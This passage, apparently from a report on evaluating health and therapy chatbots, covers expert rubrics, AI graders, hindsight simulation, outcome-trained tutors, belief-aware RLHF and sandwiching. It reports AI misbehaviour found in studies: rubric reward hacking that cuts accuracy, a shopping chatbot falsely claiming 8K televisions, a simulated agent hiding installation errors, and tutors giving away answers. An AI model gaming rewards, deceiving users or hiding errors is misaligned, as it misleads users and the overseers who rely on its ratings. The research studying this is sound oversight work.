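OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a large set of such rubrics. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message that a model must answer. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. A patient who wanted antibiotics might dislike a reply that earns those points.

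Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, discuss an emergency in which a clinician writes that a patient with hemophilia, a disorder that impairs blood clotting, has a large joint bleed that won't stop. The patient has received clotting factor, but their blood pressure is still falling. The AI model's reply recommends fluids and more clotting factor.

| Criterion | Points available | Does it apply to the reply? | Points given |
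|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the clinician to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the clinician to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | No, it gives no dose | 0 |

The total is −3. The grader divides this by the sum of the positive points, 25, to get −0.12, which becomes a score of 0 because scores must be between 0 and 1. If the reply had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, the total would have been 17 and the score 0.68.

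The criterion about fluids gives 7 points for any mention of them, whatever the amount. In a rubric for a stabbing victim, the same criterion would give points to a reply that recommends two liters of saline, so the quality of a rubric depends on how well it fits the conversation.

As an example, a specialist could write the following rubric for the person who asks about HIV a sixth time. It assumes the person has OCD and nothing suggests they were actually exposed to the virus.

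| Criterion | Points available | Reply that declines | Reply that reassures | Reply that explains, then reassures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindly declines to answer the question again | +8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains that another answer would bring only brief relief | +6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Encourages the person to leave the doubt unanswered and get on with the evening | +4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledges the person's distress | +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
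| Promises again that the person is safe | −9 | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| Invites the person to ask again | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | 20 | −12 | −1 |
| **Score** | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Warmth still counts, but it can't make up for the promise. A question from someone who has just pricked a finger on a used needle would need a different rubric.

### How well AI graders match physicians

Training produces far too many replies for physicians to grade, so an AI model usually applies the rubric. OpenAI tested this by comparing GPT-4.1's judgments on HealthBench criteria with physicians' judgments. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to criteria that a reply meets and criteria that it fails.

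Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a random sample of 3,000 graded examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, compared with 0.681 for the physicians against each other. An AI grader can therefore stand in for a single physician reasonably well, although these averages don't show how well it grades criteria that most people would find surprising.

### What training on rubrics achieves

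In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. They varied how an AI judge graded the model's replies during training.

| What the AI judge used during training | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Its own overall impression | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
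| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that AI wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics did better than overall impressions, and AI-written rubrics matched the physicians' rubrics when the AI model had a good answer to work from. A specialist may therefore contribute nearly as much by supplying or approving one good answer as by writing a full rubric. In a related experiment, a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question. For the door-handle question, a general criterion such as "is supportive" could result in a higher score for the reassuring reply.

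Two papers from October 2026 improve on fixed, AI-written rubrics. *Rubricon* refined its rubrics in two rounds before training. At every checkpoint, the resulting model scored higher on physicians' rubrics than one trained with the strongest competing method. *MetaRubric* revised the criteria during training and scored 13.02 on the hardest HealthBench questions, compared with 8.83 for fixed criteria. Restarting training with the final criteria gave only 9.04, so the benefit seems to come from updating the criteria as the model's mistakes change. The revisions altered 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria, so a developer using this method would need to check that an unusual criterion, such as the 8 points for declining, kept its meaning.

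All of these gains are on rubrics, and a model can score higher on a rubric without giving better answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with rubrics and an accurate AI grader. A panel of three leading AI models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it was given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it was not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

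The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding things. Criteria about what an answer should contain carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. On HealthBench the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. This is a particular problem when the right action is to hold back, because a reply that rightly leaves out a treatment earns no points from criteria that list things to mention. The illustrative OCD rubric avoids this only because its writer thought in advance to give points for declining.

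AI judges may share the public's mistakes, so the panel's verdict without the rubric isn't conclusive either. They might prefer the reassuring door-handle reply if they saw both replies with no rubric.

The problem was worse with a cheaper grader. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. The grader's most common error was to accept a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. For example, it might give full marks for "kindly declines" to a reply that declines rudely. Gunjal and colleagues also graded with GPT-4o-mini, so part of their improvement may come from such errors. The errors probably don't explain all of it, because the model Mahmoud and colleagues trained with this grader still kept about three quarters of its peak gain on HealthBench.

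### Copying an expert's reasoning

Experts can't always say in advance what makes an answer good. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a paper that the company Forum AI published in October, therefore start by watching experts judge. The method has four steps:

1. Senior experts evaluate the same AI answers and explain in interviews what they noticed and what would have changed their minds.
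2. Forum AI's own experts turn the recurring reasoning into written standards with examples.
3. Other experts label a set of answers by these standards, and a senior expert settles disagreements.
4. Engineers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the labels.

The company has tested this on news. Two experts who had not helped write the standards agreed well on what kind of source an answer cited (Krippendorff's alpha 0.83) and fairly well on whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72). The AI judge's labels came close to the experts' final ones, with F1 scores of 0.81 for sources and 0.86 for neutrality.

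The company also asked two AI coding agents to devise their own standards for sources. The judge with expert standards reached a kappa of 0.79 with the experts in spotting bad sources, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents. However, the agents had no labeled examples, so the comparison does not show whether the experts' reasoning or their labels made the difference. The judge with expert standards also did much worse on whole answers, where its sourcing scores correlated only weakly with the experts' (0.37).

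Forum AI was testing its own method. Classifying a source as scholarly or journalistic is also easier than judging whether a reply will help a suicidal person. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not the same as truth, and that another equally qualified panel might have set different standards.

### When experts disagree

Mental health is a harder test. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practicing with the scales and discussing their differences, then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

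The ICC for a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from 0.09, for how clearly the chatbot stated its limits, to 0.30, for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICCs only to between 0.22 and 0.56. An ICC also falls when the replies barely differ, because there is little real variation to agree about, but that only partly explains these low values. One psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4 for stating limits, and another gave 163 of the same replies a 2.

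Disagreement was greatest on some of the most dangerous subjects. Scores deviated from the three psychiatrists' average by 0.60 points each for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, and by 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.48 for obsessive behavior and 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

In interviews, the psychiatrists described different ideas of a good reply. One looked first for anything that could hurt the person, and was lenient with replies that did no harm. Another asked whether the reply would lead the person to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. The third stressed culture and circumstances, and wanted the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. All three could accept the evidence for exposure therapy and still disagree about the reply that declines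 to reassure, in which case their average score would reflect a standard that none of them holds.

Physicians agree somewhat better on HealthBench's narrower questions. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts on whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had two graders. But they judged the criteria met 77% of the time, which makes chance agreement common, so their kappa is only about 0.36. The two trained annotators in *What Users Cannot See* reached a similar level when they looked for endorsement.

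The causes seem to differ from those among the psychiatrists. How strict each physician was overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split in 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but in only 13.4% of cases in which the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same as the 13.2% for cases without uncertainty. Developers could therefore prevent some disagreement by adding the missing facts, as with the ambulance report that left out the head injury. Most disagreement would remain, because these types of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

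OpenAI found similar limits when it asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 replies about serious mental health situations. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. By their ratings, a new version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. Disagreement on this scale matters more when deciding whether a single reply is right than when comparing two models over many replies.

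### When experts agree and are wrong

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. It was accepted practice to give these patients drugs that suppressed the extra beats, including encainide and flecainide. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives in patients whose extra beats had already responded to treatment. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports that over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

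A panel of cardiologists rating medical advice in 1985 would probably have approved of the drugs and marked down a doctor who correctly left the extra beats alone. The cardiologists might have agreed almost perfectly. They would have judged the treatment by the heart tracing, which did improve, much as an onlooker judges a trauma team by the number on the monitor.

There are many similar cases. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad, Vandross et al., 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. Of these, 146 (40%) contradicted the practice, 138 (38%) supported it, and the rest were inconclusive. The 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers have more reason to test practices they doubt.

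Experts can also agree closely without being able to predict outcomes at all. In an A/B test, a company compares two versions of a web page by showing them to different visitors and counting how many buy or sign up. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, showed 15 practitioners screenshots from 50 finished tests and asked which version had won. The practitioners all had at least two years' experience running such tests.

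| Measure | Result | What guessing would give |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 48.5% | 50% |
| Correct answers when the practitioner was confident | 49.3% | 50% |
| Tests that the majority vote got right | 24 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Agreement with the real outcomes (kappa) | −0.03 | 0 |
| Agreement with each other (kappa) | 0.53 | 0 |

The practitioners shared ideas about what makes a good page, but these ideas did not predict what visitors did. Their answers were so correlated that 15 people provided only about as much independent evidence as two, which is why the majority vote did no better than the individuals. The standard formula for n raters whose answers have correlation r is n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), which here gives 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54), or about 1.8.

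Fifty tests leave a wide margin of error, and Dooskin's company sells predictions of such tests, so it benefits if human experts look weak. But an older survey had a similar result. More than 200 practitioners predicted the results of eight tests for a prize and averaged 2.3 correct answers, which Dooskin describes as no better than chance. The practitioners saw only screenshots, though, and companies run these tests because the winner is hard to guess.

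Predicting web page tests differs from treating OCD in ways that psychologists have studied. Goldfarb and colleagues cite Kahneman and Klein (2009), who concluded that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regular patterns and experts have had long practice with feedback. A therapist who has taken many patients through exposure therapy has had both, but one who always softens the exercises has never seen what happens when they aren't softened. Feedback on suicide is rarer and slower, and Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. A developer therefore has less reason to trust one psychiatrist's verdict on suicide, or the average of three psychiatrists' verdicts.

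### How developers can respond

Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping experts' disagreements in the data instead of averaging them away. A developer who records who gave each rating, and why, can later separate an objection to the treatment from an objection to the tone. This approach suits the psychiatrists' case, where each psychiatrist had a defensible standard.

It is harder to show that a disagreement contains something worth keeping. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 lay people in Malaysia to accept or reject three AI answers to each of 107 questions, with three people per question. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers won majority support, so choosing a single winner would have discarded an acceptable answer. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern on about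 80% of the questions. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that some discarded answers reflected a coherent local or cultural view.

Keeping a record of raters' disagreement also can't help when they all agree, as in the hypothetical panel of 1985. And a chatbot still has to give the person at the door handle a single reply.

At Forum AI, a senior expert adjudicates each disputed label, and the team rewrites the standard when disputes recur. If experts hold deeply different views, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. Adjudication works well when raters have read a criterion differently or missed a fact, but when they hold different values, it only determines whose values the model learns. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to mark such cases as contested so they can test whether a model recognizes when certainty is unwarranted.

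A developer can also choose experts by their track record. Goldfarb and colleagues already have candidates work through pre-scored and ambiguous cases to check how carefully they reason. A stricter test would score candidates on cases with known outcomes, such as patients who later recovered or relapsed. This could expose a shared mistake like the one about heart drugs, if the outcomes came from a trial. Patient records alone might mislead, because doctors give different treatments to different patients.

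Track records are the hardest of these options to obtain, but they are the best where outcomes exist, because only they check experts' judgments against something other than expert opinion.

### Cost and coverage

Expert time is expensive, and rubrics allow more evaluation with the same amount of it. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that HealthBench has 48,562 distinct criteria, which 262 physicians validated. For the paper's own set of 5,200 invented patients, an AI model drafted more than 60,000 criteria from medical guidelines, and clinicians reviewed and filtered them.

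Grading with an AI judge costs very little once the criteria exist. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a short training run in which the judge cost about $12. Some lawyers now earn $400 an hour from this work, so $12 would pay for less than two minutes of their time. The $12 does not include the time experts had already spent preparing the criteria.

Low cost also tempts developers to leave experts out. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies that used AI judges in health care. Thirteen had no human experts check the judge, and the other 36 used a median of three. GPT models served as judges in 36 of the 49 studies. A judge from the same family as the model it grades may have the same gaps in knowledge, and so approve the errors those gaps cause.

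No set of rubrics covers every question people ask, so AI models will have to write many of the missing ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that AI-written rubrics did not closely resemble human ones when the model had no examples. They came closer when the model could look up rubrics people had written for similar questions. Actions that are right but look wrong are therefore at risk of scoring poorly when no expert has written a rubric for a similar case. An AI model writing a rubric for an anxious person's question might well give points for offering comfort and none for declining to.

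Developers could save money by using experts mainly where their judgment is likely to differ from that of lay people. On everyday questions, such as how to tape a finger, lay people accept most of the answers that physicians approve, so a specialist's rating adds little. Expert ratings add far more when the best action involves withholding something the user wants, or when its benefit comes long after the rating. Specialists could list such situations in their field and write rubrics for those first.

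## Can training correct for what a rater cannot see?

Experts can write rubrics only for situations they have thought of. For other situations, a developer who relies on lay raters can show them the consequences of an action before they rate it, replace their ratings with measured outcomes, or adjust the ratings to account for what the raters believed.

### Showing raters the consequences

Ratings given after the rater has seen an action's consequences are called hindsight feedback. Real consequences take time and may hurt someone, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate them. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has four steps:

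1. A real or simulated user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision.
2. A language model simulates what happens next.
3. A rater sees the conversation and the simulated outcome, and only then gives a rating.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these ratings, as in ordinary RLHF.

The developer can leave the conversation out of the simulating model's prompt, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the future sound better than it is.

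Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised simulated customers about products, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot could see a table of each option's features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an item without a required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable option.

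| Feedback used to train a Llama 2 shopping chatbot | Average rating (−1 to 1) | Average real value to the customer (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with the larger model as simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

In one conversation, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three options had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight told the truth. The truthful reply is a mild case of "right but looks wrong" because it disappoints the customer at first.

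Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop using one of two trained chatbots. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. However, these people judged finished chatbots, and a language model gave all the training ratings, so the study does not show how well human raters would use simulated outcomes.

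The same method might help the lay rater who watched a therapist decline to comfort a crying patient. Suppose a simulation of the following months raises the rater's belief that exposure is treatment from 20% to 80%, and lowers their belief that reassurance brings lasting relief from 90% to 20%. The apparent return of exposure becomes 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2, and the apparent return of reassurance becomes 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. The difference is 1.8, so the rater prefers exposure 86% of the time.

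| What the rater sees before rating | Belief that exposure is treatment | Belief that reassurance brings lasting relief | Prefers exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The session only | 20% | 90% | 12% |
| A simulation of the next hour | 20% | 100% | 10% |
| An accurate simulation of the next months | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| A simulation of the next months by a model that shares the lay belief | 20% | 90% | 12% |

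A simulation that stops too early can make the rating slightly worse, because the first hour after reassurance looks good. A simulation based on the lay belief doesn't change the rating, since it shows the rater what they already expected.

### How far ahead the rater must see

Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight feedback approaches ideal feedback as the rater sees further ahead. Suppose the rater sees N steps of what follows. Their choices then differ from those of a rater who sees everything by no more than if the difference in return had shifted by this margin:

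margin = γ^(N+1) × (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes each later step count less. The theorem assumes that rewards have fixed upper and lower limits and that the rater chooses by the same formula as in ordinary RLHF.

Suppose each step is a week, γ is 0.9, and rewards vary by at most 1 per week. The true difference between exposure and reassurance is 3, so a rater who saw everything would prefer exposure 95% of the time.

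| Weeks the rater sees | Margin | Possible chance of preferring exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0.2% to more than 99.9% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 47% to 99.8% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 87% to 98% |
| 50 | 0.05 | About 95% |

The margin covers only what happens after the simulation ends, not mistakes in the simulation. Liang and colleagues argue that such mistakes matter less when the chatbot cannot influence them, and their weaker simulator worked nearly as well. But in the shop, a table of features lists whether a television has 8K resolution. There is no such table for how a person with OCD will respond to treatment, so the simulating model would have to predict that accurately. A developer could first test whether it can by asking it to predict the results of trials it had not been trained on.

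### Training tutors on students' answers

Training on measured outcomes does not depend on the rater's beliefs. Most of this work concerns AI tutors, because a test can quickly show whether a student has learned something.

In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) collected several possible tutor replies at each point in math conversations. One model estimated how likely the student was to answer correctly after each reply, and GPT-4o graded the reply against a teaching rubric. The researchers weighted the two scores equally and trained a small language model to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

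The predicted chance of a correct next answer was 65% with the trained tutor, 49% with GPT-4o and 45% with the human tutors in the dataset. The trained tutor also scored about as well as GPT-4o on the rubric. But no real students took part, and even the original conversations used simulated ones.

The student's next answer is also a very early outcome to measure. The trained tutor did well mainly by setting smaller tasks. When a student struggled to calculate the profit on strawberries, GPT-4o worked out part of the solution and asked for the total profit, while the trained tutor asked for half of $50. That may be good teaching, but a tutor can also raise the chance of a correct answer by asking questions that are too easy. Judging heart drugs by ECG readings instead of survival carries a similar risk.

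Two university students also ranked the replies by how likely each was to produce a correct answer, but their rankings hardly agreed (Kendall's tau 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). If people cannot predict which reply will work, measuring each reply's result has an advantage over asking them.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) used a later and stricter test. The tutor discussed a problem with a simulated student, a language model that made genuine mistakes. The student then tried a similar problem and could look back only at what it had written itself. The tutor's reward was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved, so a rise from 40% to 55% correct counted as 0.25 (15 of a possible 60 points). If an AI judge found that the tutor had said something false or given away the solution, the tutor received a penalty instead.

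The penalties were needed to make the tutor give away the solution less often. In tests with the smallest model, it did so in 61% of conversations without the penalties and 31% with them, while the student's improvement was almost the same (0.23 and 0.25). Hiding the tutor's words had removed the benefit of giving answers away, but without the penalties, nothing in training discouraged it. The comparison rests on one training run per condition.

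Training also made the largest tutor model stop assigning independent work entirely. Teachers sometimes have students work alone because it helps them over several problems, but each training conversation covered only one problem. No human rater had misjudged this action, but the reward undervalued it as a rater might have, because the conversation ended before the benefit appeared.

An outcome reward may also leave other faults in place. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) tested TutorRL-7B, an earlier tutor whose reward combined simulated students' success with AI judges' ratings of its teaching. An AI judge rated only 39.8% of the tutor's replies as factually correct.

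All of these tutors depend on how closely simulated students resemble real ones. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulators on the records of 60 real learners of chess, English writing and mathematics. In chess, the simulators matched the real player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 imitating that player. Human experts also preferred a chess tutor trained with the *StudentSim* simulator to one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the tutor's students played better afterwards.

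### Delay, attribution and consent

Only one of the recent experiments measured what real students learned over a whole course. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All students had the same chatbot. Half followed a fixed sequence of problems, and an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half. Among the 770 students analyzed, those with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. The algorithm adapted the problems, not the chatbot's replies, so the trial is only indirect evidence about training a chatbot on outcomes.

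Outcomes arrived slowly in the trial, with one exam result per student after five months. A course of exposure therapy also takes time, and relapse may come later still, so a developer who waited for patients' results might be able to update a chatbot only once or twice a year. Chung and colleagues avoided the wait by having the algorithm adjust to quick signals, such as how many serious attempts a student needed, and using the exam as the final check.

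A second difficulty is working out which action caused an outcome. A patient who recovers after 300 chatbot replies may have been helped by one of them, by a therapist or by the passage of time. Macina and colleagues found that even tutors that gave away the solution in 83% to 93% of conversations produced about half as much improvement as the better tutors, apparently because students learned from their own attempts. Without a comparison group, such a tutor would seem to teach reasonably well.

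Random assignment solves the problem on average, but it needs many people. In the Houston trial of bleeding patients, 70% survived when fluid was delayed until surgery and 62% when it was started immediately. If a developer compared one patient from each group, both would live or both would die about 55% of the time. In 19% of comparisons, only the patient who received fluid immediately would survive, so the result would favor the wrong treatment. A training procedure that learned from single outcomes would need a great many of them to detect the difference.

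The third difficulty is ethical. To learn which of two replies works better, a developer has to give some people the worse one. In medicine, researchers usually justify this by uncertainty about which treatment is better, the patient's informed consent, and a plan to stop early if one group is doing badly. Chung and colleagues obtained consent and approval from an ethics board, and a student who received a less suitable Python problem lost little. Trying out replies on suicidal users would be much riskier, because reinforcement learning works partly by testing actions that turn out to be bad.

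A small trial might be justifiable for chatbots that decline to reassure people with OCD, since nobody has tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with treatment. Patients already in exposure therapy could agree to use either a version that reassures them or one that declines to, while their therapists watch for harm. The trial would test a few replies that experts had chosen in advance. The developer could use the results to check a simulator or a rubric, which would then grade the remaining replies.

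### Correcting for what the rater believes

A developer can also leave the ratings as they are and interpret them differently. If a rater marks down a therapist for seeming unkind, the rating shows that the rater dislikes unkindness, not that they dislike treatment.

Lang and colleagues used this idea to build a version of RLHF that accounts for the rater's beliefs. The developer specifies how likely the rater thinks each possible sequence of events is after seeing a particular observation. The training procedure then searches for true returns that would lead a rater with those beliefs to make the choices the rater made. They tested this on four versions of their simulations of a software agent that installs packages, using an artificial rater whose beliefs they knew exactly.

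| Package | What the rater believes when the log is empty | Result of ordinary RLHF | Result of belief-aware RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hides error messages | Hides error messages |
| CUDA | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Installs without hiding errors | Skips the installation, the best policy here |
| NumPy | 90% chance of success | Skips the installation | Installs with default settings, the best policy |
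| NumPy | 10% chance of success | Installs with long messages | Installs with default settings, the best policy |

The belief-aware version found the best policy in three of the four cases, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. Lang and colleagues attributed the success in the second row to luck, because their theory predicted that the ratings did not contain enough information.

Even unlimited ratings would not supply the missing information. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent chose to hide errors. The rater's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two possibilities, weighted by the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. It consists of every change to the true returns that leaves all the rater's averages the same, apart from adding a constant to everything.

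In the therapy example, suppose the developer knows that the rater thinks exposure has a 20% chance of being treatment rather than unkindness, and has worked out from many comparisons that exposure's apparent return is −1.2. Treatment could be worth +2 and unkindness −2, as in the original example. But treatment could also be worth −2 and unkindness −1, because 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × (−1) = −1.2. A model trained on the first pair of values would use exposure, while one trained on the second would avoid it.

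We can tell which pair is right by changing the scene, but not by collecting more ratings of the same one. Suppose the rater first hears from a recovered patient and is certain that the exposure is treatment. They will then prefer the exposure to reassurance 77% of the time if treatment is worth +2 to them, but only 6% of the time if it is worth −2.

Even then, the developer has to know the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided there is no ambiguity. But the beliefs may be hard to determine. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that raters' preferences also depend on how capable they think the AI agent is, and that priming the raters could change those preferences. In their example, a car can take a short road along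 a cliff or a longer, safer one, and the short road is better only if the car will drive well enough to stay on it.

A rater could reasonably apply the same thinking to OCD. Declining to reassure someone is a good first step if the chatbot will then support them through the anxiety, but perhaps not if it will just repeat its refusal. A low rating might therefore reflect doubts about what the chatbot will do next rather than about exposure therapy.

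### What the rater never notices

Nobody can list a rater's beliefs about every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose describing beliefs in terms of features, such as how scary a story is. Their human belief model has three main parts: the features that matter to the rater, how strongly each is actually present, and how strongly the rater believes it is present. The rater's judgment adds up the believed strengths of the features, each multiplied by how much the rater likes that feature. A developer who knows the model can infer those likes and dislikes from ratings of a few well-chosen examples.

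Training can correct for what a rater misses only if the rater sometimes notices each feature. In one example, a person rates pieces of computer code and misses a security flaw in one of them. If no other piece has a flaw that the person notices, the ratings don't show how much the person dislikes flaws. Training could even produce an estimate that the person likes flaws. Adding one piece with an obvious flaw solves the problem, even if the person still misses the hidden one.

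In the OCD example, the equivalent feature is that an act comforts someone now but keeps their problem going. A lay rater may not see this in reassurance, but would probably see it in buying a drink for a friend who is trying to quit alcohol. If the rater dislikes buying the drink, and an AI model knows that reassurance has the same feature, the rater's own values count against reassurance.

Lang and Forré suggest using a capable AI model's internal representations as the list of features. A developer might imitate what the rater would notice by instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They present these as preliminary ideas and report no experiments. The imitation would have to be accurate in the cases that laypeople misjudge. A developer could check this by asking real raters what they think is happening.

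### Giving some raters more weight

A simpler correction is to give more weight to raters who seem reliable. If nine lay raters and one expert judge the therapy scene, the expert's vote would need to count almost eight times as much as a lay rater's for exposure to score as high as reassurance.

If the developer estimates reliability by agreement with the other raters, the expert will look like the least reliable person in the group, and their ratings will count for less. Testing raters on questions with known answers is safer, but the test has to include questions whose correct answers are surprising. Otherwise, a lay rater who does well on questions about coughs and sprained fingers would also count heavily on questions about exposure therapy.

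Lang and colleagues mention a related approach of combining a few expensive ratings from people who can see everything with many cheap ratings from people who cannot. This avoids guessing who is reliable, but somebody still has to obtain the full information.

### "Does not know" or "does not want"

Belief-aware training assumes the developer already knows what raters believe. A developer who has only the ratings must infer both the raters' beliefs and their values, and different combinations of the two can explain the same choices.

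| | A rater who does not know | A rater who does not want |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that exposure is treatment | 20% | 95% |
| Value of exposure if it is treatment | +2 | −1.2 |
| Value of exposure if it is only unkindness | −2 | −1.2 |
| Apparent return of exposure | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Apparent return of reassurance | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Prefers exposure | 12% | 12% |

The first rater wants the patient to recover but doesn't recognize the treatment. The second knows that exposure works but thinks nobody should put a crying person through it, and values reassurance at +0.8 whether or not the relief lasts. Nobody could distinguish the two raters from their ratings of this scene, however many they gave. Lang and colleagues cite a more general 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong, that we cannot learn both how a person chooses and what they value from their choices without further assumptions.

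A developer could assume that raters and experts want the same thing and disagree only because their beliefs differ. This is plausible for a bleeding patient, whom nearly everyone wants to survive, but much less plausible for triage. Another possible assumption is that raters can accurately report what they expect to happen, in which case the developer could ask them directly.

Hindsight feedback is a third way to tell the two raters apart. If an accurate simulation convinces the first rater that exposure probably works, their preference for it rises from 12% to 86%, while the second rater's stays at 12%. The developer has to assume that the simulation changed beliefs, not values. A rater whose preference stays at 12% may instead not believe the simulation.

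A developer who assumes that every objection comes from ignorance can dismiss any low rating, even one from a patient who understands exposure therapy and has decided against it.

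## Can a non-expert be helped to judge an expert action?

A developer can help a lay rater reach a better verdict instead of reinterpreting the one they give. An AI model could explain why a therapist lets a patient cry, or two models could debate the choice in front of the rater. But a model could defend a cruel therapist just as fluently, so the rater needs help that makes true explanations more convincing than false ones.

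### The sandwiching test

Researchers can test such help on questions where experts already know the answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues ran experiments on it in 2022. In the test, known as sandwiching, non-experts work with an AI model and try to match experts:

1. Researchers choose questions that experts can answer reliably and non-experts can't.
2. Non-experts answer the questions with the model's help, without consulting an expert.
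3. Researchers compare their answers with the experts'.

Suppose lay raters without help agree with OCD specialists on 40% of therapy scenes, and specialists agree with each other on 90%. If a model's help raises the lay raters' agreement with specialists to 65%, it closes half the gap. Researchers hope a method that closes most of the gap would also work on questions no expert can answer.

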